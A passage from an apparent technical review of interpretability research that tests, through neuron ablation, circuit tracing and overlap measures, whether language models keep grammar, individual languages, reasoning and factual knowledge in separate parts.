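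A version with mean ablation narrowed the gap further, with drops of 7.88 points for the selected units and 5.82 for random ones. This version gave every removed unit the same value, the average over all units in all layers, whereas mean ablation usually gives each unit its own average. In five of the models the shared value was almost exactly zero, so the test was nearly the same as the first one, which set units to zero. The increased damage from removing random units probably comes from the other two models, GPT-2 and Gemma. A shared value may be just as unnatural for a unit as zero, so the experiment doesn't settle whether unfamiliar activations caused the damage.

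No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 patterns, and the most general one, in Gemma, was in the top 1% for 52. If a model had one module for syntax, the same units should appear for most of the patterns. The patterns that most clearly shared units were those involving agreement.

| Kind of agreement | Overlap within the kind | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
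| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 68.91% | 22.05% | 8.23% |
| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.29% | 23.17% | 6.78% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girl saw herself") | 23.10% | 15.26% | 5.72% |

Patterns involving quantifiers or irregular word forms shared very few units even with others in their own category. English grammar looks more like a collection of small mechanisms than one system, at least at the level of single units. Results in Russian and Chinese were similar but less consistent. Across 57 languages tested in Gemma, those with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46).

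The researchers also tested whether agreement units respond only to grammar. They replaced a noun or verb in a correct sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. The units that best distinguished these pairs overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. Different kinds of agreement overlap with each other somewhat more, which the researchers take as a sign that agreement units mainly track syntax. But the agreement units overlapped more with these word-change units than with the units for other kinds of grammar, where the overlap was only 6% to 8%.

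Some of that overlap could come from the noun and verb forms, since changing "keys" to "key" changes the word as well as its grammatical number. Whatever the cause, the experiment doesn't isolate a set of units used only for syntax. The researchers also tested the removal of each set only on the pattern it came from. To show that the model has a separate module for agreement, they would need to show that removing its units doesn't impair the model's handling of word meaning and facts.

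When the researchers searched the outputs of attention heads and MLPs separately, agreement mainly involved MLP units, and the units for two of the three kinds of agreement were concentrated in the final layers. Patterns that link distant parts of a sentence, such as a question word and the gap it fills in "What did she buy?", relied more on attention, as expected. Few syntactic units of any kind were in the middle layers, where earlier probing work had placed syntax. The results of the two methods may differ because a probe tests what information a layer contains, while this search found units that react to an error at the end of the sentence.

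### Natural word order and artificial rules

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) separated how models judge sentences under ordinary grammar from how they judge them under invented rules that depend on counting words. Human grammar is hierarchical, which means that words form phrases and phrases form larger phrases. An invented rule might instead require "doesn't" to be the fifth word of every negative sentence, so that "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" is correct.

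They built 18 such grammars in English, Italian and Japanese, half of them hierarchical. Six models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters saw ten labelled examples from a grammar and had to judge a new sentence. To choose units, the researchers didn't look for high activity. They estimated each unit's effect on the answer:

estimated effect = (activation on altered sentence − activation on original) × gradient

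The gradient is the rate at which the gap between the "Yes" and "No" scores changes with that unit's activation. The product approximates the result of resampled ablation for every unit at once, so the researchers didn't have to run the model separately for each one.

The top 1% of units for one hierarchical grammar overlapped strongly with those for another, but much less with the units for counting rules. To remove each set, the researchers replaced its units' activity with their average activity at the same position in the prompt. As a baseline, they removed the same number of random units from each layer. Removing the hierarchical set did more harm to judgements of natural grammar, while removing the counting set did more harm to judgements of the artificial rules. Removing random units did less harm than either. These opposite effects are what a double dissociation requires. They were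 clear in the Llama-3.1 models, Mistral and the larger of two Qwen models, but not in Llama-2 or the smaller Qwen model, and mostly not for Japanese.

The hierarchical units found with English sentences also mattered when the researchers replaced every word with an invented one, so the mechanism can't depend entirely on the words' meanings. This result is better evidence for a distinct syntactic process than a contrast between sentences and non-words.

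It is less certain that the units process hierarchy, because the researchers made every incorrect sentence in the hierarchical grammars by swapping its last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a". A model could reject this without analysing phrases, because "a" should come before "chapter". Repeating the same error may also explain why the hierarchical grammars shared so many units, while BLiMP's far more varied errors mostly did not. The experiment compared natural grammar only with a counting rule, so it can't show whether these units are also needed for word meaning or facts.

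### Neurons for languages but not for school subjects

Facts and topics seem to leave much weaker traces in single neurons than languages do. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) compared four groups of school subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science) with four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code). The study examined all 939,008 MLP neurons across Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

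They measured a neuron's preference for a domain, such as Chinese or biomedicine, as

share = mean activity in that domain / sum of its mean activities in all four domains

A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in each domain. The researchers called a neuron strongly selective if its share exceeded 0.60 in one domain. They first excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest overall activity, which addresses the problem of outliers.

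No neuron was strongly selective for a subject, and 99% of neurons had a maximum share of 0.388 or less. Yet a linear probe identified the subject of a question from the model's activations more than 85% of the time. Depending on the model, 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons were strongly selective for a language or for code.

To test whether the neurons mattered, Armstrong and colleagues zeroed the 2% most selective for each domain, measured the damage, and subtracted the damage caused by zeroing the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, they measured damage as the rise in loss, in nats. When loss rises by one nat, the model gives the correct next token about a third of its former probability, on average.

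| Model | Damage to the same language or code | Damage to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

The negative numbers mean that removing another language's neurons did slightly less harm than removing random ones. In the most extreme case, removing Mistral's Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which divides the average probability of the correct token by about 5,000. It raised the loss on English by only 0.013 nats. These are the sharpest dissociations from neuron removal described so far. Outliers are unlikely to explain them, because damaging outliers would harm every language.

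Armstrong and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they call the subject results flat. Removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy on that subject by 0.121 to 0.181 on average (on a scale from 0 to 1), and on other subjects by 0.031 to 0.076. The effect on the target subject was at most 2.4 times the effect on the others. Much of the damage to other subjects came from removing the neurons for elementary science, which harmed every subject, probably because elementary science questions rely on everyday vocabulary and common sense. Neurons may specialise weakly by subject, but far less than they do by language.

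The study also measured languages by loss on running text but subjects by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A model can assign much less probability to the right answer and still choose it, so accuracy may miss damage that loss would detect. The sets of neurons overlapped very little for both languages and subjects, but this is weak evidence that the sets have separate functions. Each set contains the neurons most specific to one language or subject, so the sets would be nearly disjoint even if that specificity were slight.

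### Methods for finding language neurons

Earlier methods for finding language-selective neurons differ mainly in what they count as selective. Armstrong and colleagues describe LAPE, a 2024 method that measures how often each neuron is active in each language and computes the entropy of those frequencies, which is low if the neuron is active in only one language. In 2026, Le and Li introduced CRANE, which instead estimates how relevant each neuron is to the model's output. They found that removing the neurons LAPE identifies for a language did almost no damage specific to that language.

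A neuron can therefore be active without being necessary. Activity can still help find candidates, since Armstrong and colleagues also selected neurons by activity, and removing them caused very large, specific damage. Their measure uses how strongly a neuron activates, whereas LAPE uses only how often. The two studies also removed different numbers of neurons from different models, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

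### Training data and the mathematics test

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast between languages and subjects to the training text. Chinese, English and code use largely different tokens, so training on one repeatedly adjusts some neurons and leaves many others unchanged. Texts on biology and physics use the same English grammar and much of the same vocabulary, so training on them adjusts the same neurons. If this is right, syntax and world knowledge should be hard to separate at the level of neurons, because almost every sentence that trains a model on a fact also trains it on grammar.

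The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by varying the training data. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation. A model needs to produce Chinese characters only when it writes Chinese, so neurons that raise the scores of those characters would be necessary only for Chinese. Such neurons would separate the vocabularies of two languages without separating their grammar or meaning. This account fits the finding that the Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the last layers, where a model prepares its next token.

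As further support, the researchers cite a test of school mathematics with questions in English. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

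The test had only 150 questions, so a score of about one third has a standard error of nearly 4 percentage points. Each model also had only one random set of neurons removed for comparison. In Qwen, removing that set raised the score by 5.3 points, which is presumably noise. In all three models, removing the code neurons lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 points compared with random removal, a drop that noise can't easily explain. Mathematics and code therefore seem to share neurons, perhaps because both involve symbols and exact steps. By the strict definition, the code neurons are then not a module for code, since removing them also harms mathematics.

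The evidence for the training-data explanation is much weaker. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the Chinese neurons changed the mathematics score by +0.7 points in Mistral, −1.3 in Qwen and −10.0 in Llama. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this order to the amount of Chinese mathematics in each model's training data, but they only presume those amounts. The difference between Mistral and Qwen is three questions out of 150. The order is also surprising, because Alibaba, a Chinese company, probably trained Qwen on more Chinese mathematics than Meta used for Llama, yet Llama's score fell far more.

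Researchers could test directly whether separate tokens create separate neurons by training two copies of a small model on the same texts, but writing all the biology texts for one copy in a substitute alphabet. If separate tokens do create separate neurons, only the copy trained with the substitute alphabet should develop neurons whose removal worsens its performance on biology but not physics. The researchers would also have to check that removing these neurons had made the copy lose knowledge of biology, not just the ability to read or write the new letters.

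## Tracing circuits and measuring how far they overlap

Removing a set of neurons can show that a task depends on them, but the task may depend on many other parts too. Circuit finding is the search for a small set of connections, called a circuit, that can do one task nearly as well as the whole model, even when all other connections carry misleading values. With one circuit for grammatical agreement and another for capital cities, a researcher can measure how much they overlap.

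### Ranking connections with a pair of prompts

Researchers first treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, plus the input and the output scores. Because every component reads from the residual stream, an edge leads from each node to every later one. Even the small 410-million-parameter Pythia model has 80,581 edges, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

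She then needs a clean prompt and an altered one with a different right answer, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". She also needs a measure of success, for instance

m = probability of plural verbs − probability of singular verbs

To test one edge exactly, she runs the clean prompt but lets that edge carry its value from the altered prompt, and records how much m changes. This is resampled ablation of a single connection, and it takes a new run for every edge. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

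estimated effect of the edge from u to v = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm

Here zᵤ is the output of component u on the clean prompt, and z′ᵤ is its output on the altered one. The gradient ∇ᵥm gives the rate at which m changes with each entry of the input to component v. Suppose each of these vectors has two entries. If the output of u changes by (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (−0.4, 0.2), the estimate is −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4, so swapping the value on this edge should lower m by about 0.4. Two forward passes supply all the outputs, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients.

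The estimate assumes that m changes linearly with the activation, so it fails where m levels off. Suppose m equals an activation x until x reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If x is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one, the swap lowers m by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient over points between the two prompts. The gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying that by the change in x, −3, gives the correct effect of −1. In practice researchers use a limited number of points, and the result is still an approximation.

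### Faithfulness and the number of edges

The researcher ranks the edges by the size of their estimated effects and ignores the sign, because an edge that favours the wrong answer is also part of how the model handles the task. She keeps the top n edges and lets all the others carry values from the altered prompt. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance survives:

F = (m of the circuit − m on the altered prompt) / (m of the whole model − m on the altered prompt)

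If the whole model scores 0.80 on the original prompt and −0.70 on the altered one, and the circuit scores 0.60, then F is 1.30/1.50, or 0.87. A circuit with F = 0 scores the same as the whole model does on the altered prompt. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that lower the whole model's score.

The first edges added to a circuit raise its faithfulness quickly, but reaching 1 requires many unimportant edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, by Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle, therefore keeps the smallest number of edges that gives a faithfulness of at least 0.85, so circuit size varies by task. On average, subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of a model's edges, while recalling the colour of an object from a list needed 3.00%.

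### Three measures of overlap

For two circuits A and B, researchers use these measures:

intersection over union (IoU) = edges in both / edges in either

A's recall of B = edges in both / edges in B

cross-task faithfulness = F when circuit A performs B's task

The difference in size limits how high the IoU can be. In a model with 100,000 edges, the agreement circuit would have 710 edges and the colour circuit 3,000. Even if the colour circuit contained the whole agreement circuit, their IoU would be only 710/3,000, or about 0.24. The colour circuit's recall of the agreement circuit would then be 1, and the agreement circuit's recall of the colour circuit would be 0.24. An IoU of 0.15 would therefore be high, because it would mean that the circuits share about 484 edges, or 68% of the agreement circuit.

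IoU and recall also count every edge equally, whereas cross-task faithfulness gives more credit for edges that contribute more to performance. But cross-task faithfulness can be too strict, because a circuit with nearly everything a task needs may score close to zero if it lacks one indispensable edge. It can also be too generous to a circuit that happens to leave out edges that work against the answer.

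### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues found circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples for each of ten tasks. Five tasks tested formal competence, which covers grammar and word meaning. These included grammatical agreement, choosing between "never" and "ever", forming the plurals of invented nouns, and naming the category a rose belongs to. The other five tested functional competence and included recalling which object is in which box, giving a year later than a stated one, and naming capitals.

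| Pair of tasks | Median IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

By IoU, the formal circuits overlap with each other only 0.04 more than they do with the functional ones. If formal competence had its own set of edges, the formal circuits should overlap strongly with each other and hardly at all with the functional ones. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are almost the same task. The three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects had an average overlap of 0.27. Hanna and colleagues also grouped the tasks by their patterns of overlap. Agreement, "never" and the invented plurals came together, but the functional task about years joined them before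 the remaining formal tasks did.

Some of the overlap comes from MLPs. Every circuit included every MLP, and nearly all the edges common to all the circuits connected one MLP to another, throughout the depth of the model. Excluding these edges reduced the circuits to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The overlap between functional and formal tasks does not seem to come only from the model having to read the question. Circuits for two control tasks without ordinary language, sums written in symbols and repeating random tokens, still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

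Cross-task faithfulness divides the tasks more clearly. All five formal tasks formed one group, separate from the functional tasks, and the two tasks about capitals formed another. The same division appeared when Hanna and colleagues selected whole components, or single entries of the components' outputs, instead of edges. However, a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, so the formal tasks may share some important parts but do not run on one common circuit.

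### Different circuits for the same task

Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is weak evidence that the tasks use different circuits if repeated searches on the same task also give different results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. Across three small models and three tasks, the average IoU between the resulting circuits was 0.561. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

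Part of the instability comes from the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 exactly and found that an edge's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. Attribution patching added noise that often pushed the variation above the average.

The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one combination of settings produced a circuit for the task about years whose IoU with the most typical circuit was only 0.086. Circuits for the agreement task varied less, with IoUs from 0.53 to 0.96. But none of the circuits for either task had more than 33 edges, and the agreement circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about three quarters of the prompts. They were much poorer explanations of the model than circuits with a faithfulness of 0.85, which may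 be more stable.

Other searches are sensitive to details that should not matter. ACDC, an older method, goes through the edges one by one and drops those whose replacement barely changes the output. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer gives substantially different circuits. Changing only the people's names in the prompts had a similar effect on attribution patching. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a variant of attribution patching that is at least as stable as the usual one and often more so. It also finds that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so a circuit found for "agreement" may apply to only one kind of sentence.

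Makou and colleagues tested whether such differences affect what the circuits do. They used ACDC to find circuits for a simple copying task in five Pythia models. The model read a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and had to produce "D". The words were rare in some versions of the task and common in others. Pairs of circuits for words of the same frequency had an average IoU between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the model, and pairs for words of different frequencies overlapped only slightly less.

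The edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency were not specialised for that frequency. Adding them to the edges common to all the circuits helped with words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as with words of that frequency. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern. Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow two different rules. The method found separate mechanisms in those models, so it can detect real differences.

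When tasks are compared, the realistic maximum IoU is the overlap between repeated searches, perhaps 0.4 to 0.8, rather than 1. The formal tasks' median of 0.15 is well below that. Their circuits also transferred badly, whereas the copying circuits for rare and common words were 72% to 97% accurate on each other's material in all but the smallest Pythia model. Unstable searches are therefore unlikely to explain all the differences among the formal circuits.

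The results of transfer tests also depend on which edges the researcher keeps. A circuit can look up to 85 percentage points more accurate if the researcher keeps every outgoing edge of each selected component instead of only the selected edges. Hanna and colleagues' circuits have this advantage because they consist of whole components, covering about a quarter of the model. This could raise cross-task faithfulness in general, but it doesn't explain why formal circuits did better on formal tasks than on functional ones.

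### Forty-six tasks in six larger models

Han and colleagues' conclusion was much more favorable to modules. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, grouped by the brain network each task is expected to engage in humans. Eight tasks tested language. Twenty tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and computer code, which counts as functional competence despite its name. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an iron chain floats, and nine tested social reasoning, such as judging how someone feels after losing a competition.

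They used attribution patching to estimate how much each hidden neuron in the MLPs favoured the right answer, and added up the estimates over all the examples of a task. For each task they kept the neurons with the highest totals, up to 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons, which is 1,311 neurons in the smallest model. The average IoU was 12.9% for pairs of tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for pairs in different domains.

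They then removed the neurons chosen for one task and tested the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. A problem counted as correct only if the model got both versions right.

| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Drop on other tasks in domain (points) | Drop on other domains (points) |
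|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language was the most separate domain. Removing other domains' neurons also lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points, so language and the reasoning domains as a group show a double dissociation. The evidence for a social module is weaker because the difference between the two drops in accuracy was not statistically significant.

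Han and colleagues' method of removing neurons exaggerates the contrast. They replaced each neuron's activity with its value on an altered version of the problem being tested. This tests only what differs between the two inputs, so it could miss a grammar neuron that the model needs to read both "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Within a domain, the replacement also pushes the model towards the wrong answer rather than only removing information.

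Tests with average values are more convincing because they avoid both problems, and they still found the separation, though the effect was smaller. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing language neurons this way lowered accuracy by 6.2 points on other language tasks and by 0.6 points on other domains. The original method lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 19.6 points.

Han and colleagues also let this model write freely about why a rubber band weakens in a hot car. When they removed 5% of its neurons, chosen for language, it made grammatical errors but explained the physics correctly. Removing 5% chosen for physical reasoning instead led to grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, though it comes from one question.

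### Raw overlaps and chance

The overlaps of 12.9% and 3.0% are raw values, so they can be compared with chance. Han and colleagues rescaled the overlaps only for a diagram, making each task's values add up to one, and the rescaled numbers have no simple chance level.

Two random sets of sizes |A| and |B|, drawn from N units, share |A||B|/N units on average. In the smallest model, two random sets of 1,311 neurons would share between one and two neurons on average, for an IoU of about 0.05%. Given the average overlaps, two tasks in the same domain would share about 300 neurons, and two in different domains about 76. Even tasks in different domains therefore overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would.

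The same is true of the edge circuits. Two random circuits with 0.71% and 3.00% of the edges would have an IoU of about 0.006, and Hanna and colleagues found that nearly all their overlaps were significantly above chance. But random sets are too easy a baseline, because some parts of a model, such as the MLPs found in every circuit, matter for almost any task. A better test shuffles the domain labels and checks whether tasks within a real domain overlap more than tasks in the shuffled groups. Han and colleagues' domains passed this test in all six models.

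### GPT-2 and vocabulary as controls

The grouping could come from the prompts rather than from anything the models compute. To check, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which got both versions right on 77% of language problems but on less than 10% in each reasoning domain. It usually gave the same answer to both versions. Overlap was still 2.67 times higher within domains than across them, but most of this difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant.

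This result suggests that the prompts alone do not produce separate reasoning domains. It doesn't show that the ability to reason causes the separation, since GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways. Han and colleagues call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the effect sizes they report are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models.

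The second control grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were in vocabulary or meaning, instead of by neuron overlap. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, measured how well each grouping matched the four domains. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best alternative, which used a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences, scored 0.39, and grouping by the words used scored 0.12. Being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after controlling for each kind of similarity, but the effect was much smaller after controlling for sentence meaning than for the others.

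These comparisons cover the prompts but not the answers. The answer is a number in most arithmetic tasks and a feeling in many social tasks, so arithmetic tasks would share neurons that help to choose among numbers even if their calculations differed. Seven of the nine physical tasks also used the same template, with two worked examples before the question. A useful further test would be to ask for physical and arithmetic answers in the same form, such as "A" or "B".

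### Why the two comparisons disagree

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main unit | Edges between components | Hidden neurons in MLPs |
| Models | Five, 2 to 8 billion parameters | Six, 24 to 123 billion parameters |
| Tasks | 10 in two groups | 46 in four groups |
| Units kept | Enough for 85% of performance | Top 0.1% |
| Overlap within groups | 0.15 and 0.11 | 0.129 |
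| Overlap across groups | 0.11 | 0.030 |

The threshold probably explains much of the disagreement. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The size of the sets determines the chance level in the last column.

| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Ratio | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 0.03 |
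| 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

At 5%, the ratio is about the same as that of Hanna and colleagues' medians for formal and mixed pairs (0.15/0.11). The most influential neurons are quite specific to a domain, while the many weaker ones are much less so. A circuit that has to recover 85% of performance needs some of those weaker parts. The larger sets still differ causally, though. Removing 5% of the Qwen model's neurons lowered accuracy by 43 points within domains and about 17 across them.

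Measured overlap also depends on the choice of unit, because two tasks could share every MLP and still use different neurons inside. An edge into an MLP indicates that the MLP uses some information, but not which of its tens of thousands of neurons use it. Hanna and colleagues' finer analysis doesn't settle whether tasks share these hidden neurons, because its "neurons" are entries in the vectors that components add to the residual stream, not the hidden neurons that Han and colleagues studied.

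Han and colleagues left attention heads out of their analysis and measured attribution only at the last token of the prompt. In "The keys on the cabinet", this misses any neuron that recognises the plural at "keys". Much of the processing that different tasks share, such as recognising words, could happen at earlier tokens, so the method may overstate how separate the domains are.

Model size is a weaker explanation for the disagreement about language, because even GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, showed some division between language and other tasks. A model's size and ability may matter more for the divisions among kinds of reasoning.

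The way Han and colleagues grouped their tasks also makes their result more likely. Five of their eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, and three of those are versions of "this dish" and "these dishes". Hanna and colleagues chose more varied formal tasks, and their functional group mixed arithmetic, facts and keeping track of objects. Their three tracking tasks overlapped highly with one another, as one would expect if functional competence consists of several modules.

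Comparing complex tasks can also miss a step they share. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) therefore isolates one step, working out which parts of an expression belong together, and compares the circuits used for it in sentences and in arithmetic expressions of similar complexity. The circuits were still largely separate. The tasks are more closely matched than in most comparisons of language with reasoning, although words and numbers also differ as tokens.

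The two studies' causal results agree more than their overlap figures suggest. Formal circuits perform other formal tasks better than functional ones, and removing language neurons harms language more than reasoning. Both results support partly separate mechanisms for language and reasoning. The evidence on world knowledge is less certain. Hanna and colleagues' tasks about capitals did not fit either main group, and Han and colleagues did not test recall of these facts. Han and colleagues' physical tasks come closest, since word meanings alone don't determine whether an object will float, but these tasks also require the model to apply its knowledge to a new situation.

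Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because computations that share neurons interfere with each other, both when the model uses them together and when training changes one of them. *Pre-carved Niches* (2026) examines this idea by applying their method at every training step of a 410-million-parameter model. The idea appears to conflict with the earlier finding that almost no neurons are selective for school subjects. Both may hold because the earlier study ranked neurons by how active they were, while attribution ranks them by their effect on a particular answer, and a neuron can be active for every subject but affect the answer in only one.

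### Grammar and word meaning within language

Neither study separates syntax from word meaning. Each has only one task on word meaning, in which the model names the category that roses or sapphires belong to, and each groups that task with grammar, so the group averages can't show whether the two use different parts of the model. Even if it were grouped separately, one task would not be enough, especially since it may partly test world knowledge. Researchers would need to use several tasks of each kind and test whether removing the parts used for one kind leaves performance on the other intact.

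The evidence from other methods depends on the unit of analysis. Saha and colleagues could separate the two by direction but not by neuron. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* found a modest overlap between units for agreement and units that respond to a change of word.

Attention heads seem to overlap more. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compares two kinds of sets of heads. Removing one kind makes a model answer like a person with Broca's aphasia, which mainly affects grammar and fluency. Removing the other makes it answer like a person with Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense. Across 13 pairs of these sets, the two shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. Without heads that were tied in both rankings, they shared 383, compared with 156 expected by chance. This is evidence against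 separate heads for the two kinds of impairment, but one head can carry grammar and meaning along different directions. The sets also rarely produced the same type of impairment on a second task, so they may not correspond to general abilities.

### The shares of MLPs and attention

The edges shared by all the formal and functional circuits were mostly between MLPs. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much MLPs contribute to syntax alone. The researchers trained Llama-3 8B to rewrite sentences, for example by turning "She can swim" into "Can she swim?" or an active sentence into a passive one. They then zeroed the output of each attention head and MLP in turn and measured the drop in the probability of the token that marks the new structure. MLPs accounted for 65% of the total drop and attention for 35%.

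MLPs hold about four fifths of the weights in this model's layers, so their 65% share of the effect is, if anything, lower than their size would suggest, and it doesn't show that they specialise in syntax. The figure also doesn't accurately measure how attention heads and MLPs divide the work, because self-repair can hide a head's importance and zero ablation can exaggerate an MLP's.

Chen and colleagues found no single head that acted as a bottleneck, and the probability of the right token stayed near zero until about layer 20 of 32. They attribute 38% of the contribution to layers 24 to 32, which is only a moderate concentration because those are more than a quarter of the layers. Although attention has the smaller share, it is still necessary because only attention heads move information between tokens. The experiment included no task on word meaning or facts, so it did not test whether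 the MLPs that help to rearrange a sentence also store knowledge about the world.

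## Locating world knowledge and testing the location by editing

Chen and colleagues measured what MLPs contribute to rearranging a sentence, but researchers have more often treated MLPs as where a model stores its facts. That idea dates from 2020 and began with the formula for an MLP.

### Neurons as keys and values

Written out neuron by neuron, the output of an MLP is

output = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

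Here x is the residual stream at one token, kᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, vᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream, and f is the curve that flattens negative values. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that this is almost the formula for looking something up in a memory. The key kᵢ determines which texts activate the neuron, and the value vᵢ is what the model retrieves. (Attention heads have keys and values of their own, which are unrelated.)

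They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each of 160 of its 65,536 neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these and found at least one for every neuron. In the first nine layers, most patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, more patterns concerned the subject matter, such as television shows.

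The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top-ranked token for a neuron's value was the next token in the text that activated the neuron most. In the upper layers this was true of up to 3.5% of neurons, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority. A typical text also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual neuron. So even if each neuron is a memory, a prediction usually combines hundreds of them. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has since revived interest in reading these vectors without first training an autoencoder.

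### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made a bolder claim, that a handful of neurons express each fact. They gave a 12-layer BERT sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored every MLP neuron at the blank:

score = a × (average gradient of P as the activation rises from 0 to a)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. This is integrated gradients, which circuit researchers use for edges, with zero as the starting point. A neuron could also score highly because it handles the prompt's wording or grammar, so Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that scored highly across many differently worded prompts for the same fact.

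An average of 4.13 neurons remained for each fact. Two facts of the same kind, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts of different kinds shared only 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for high activation alone had almost no effect.

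The number of neurons is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. The effect is also modest. A 29% fall would lower the right answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, which will often still be the highest. The neurons help the model recall the fact, but the model must either use other parts as well or compensate for the loss.

### Tracing the Space Needle to Seattle

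*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a second method, causal tracing, and located facts in the middle layers instead of the top ones. It tested GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

In the first run, the researcher records all the activations. In the second, she adds random noise to the starting vectors of "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer. In the third, she adds the same noise but restores one state, the residual stream at one token after one layer, to its value from the first run. The effect of that state is

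indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

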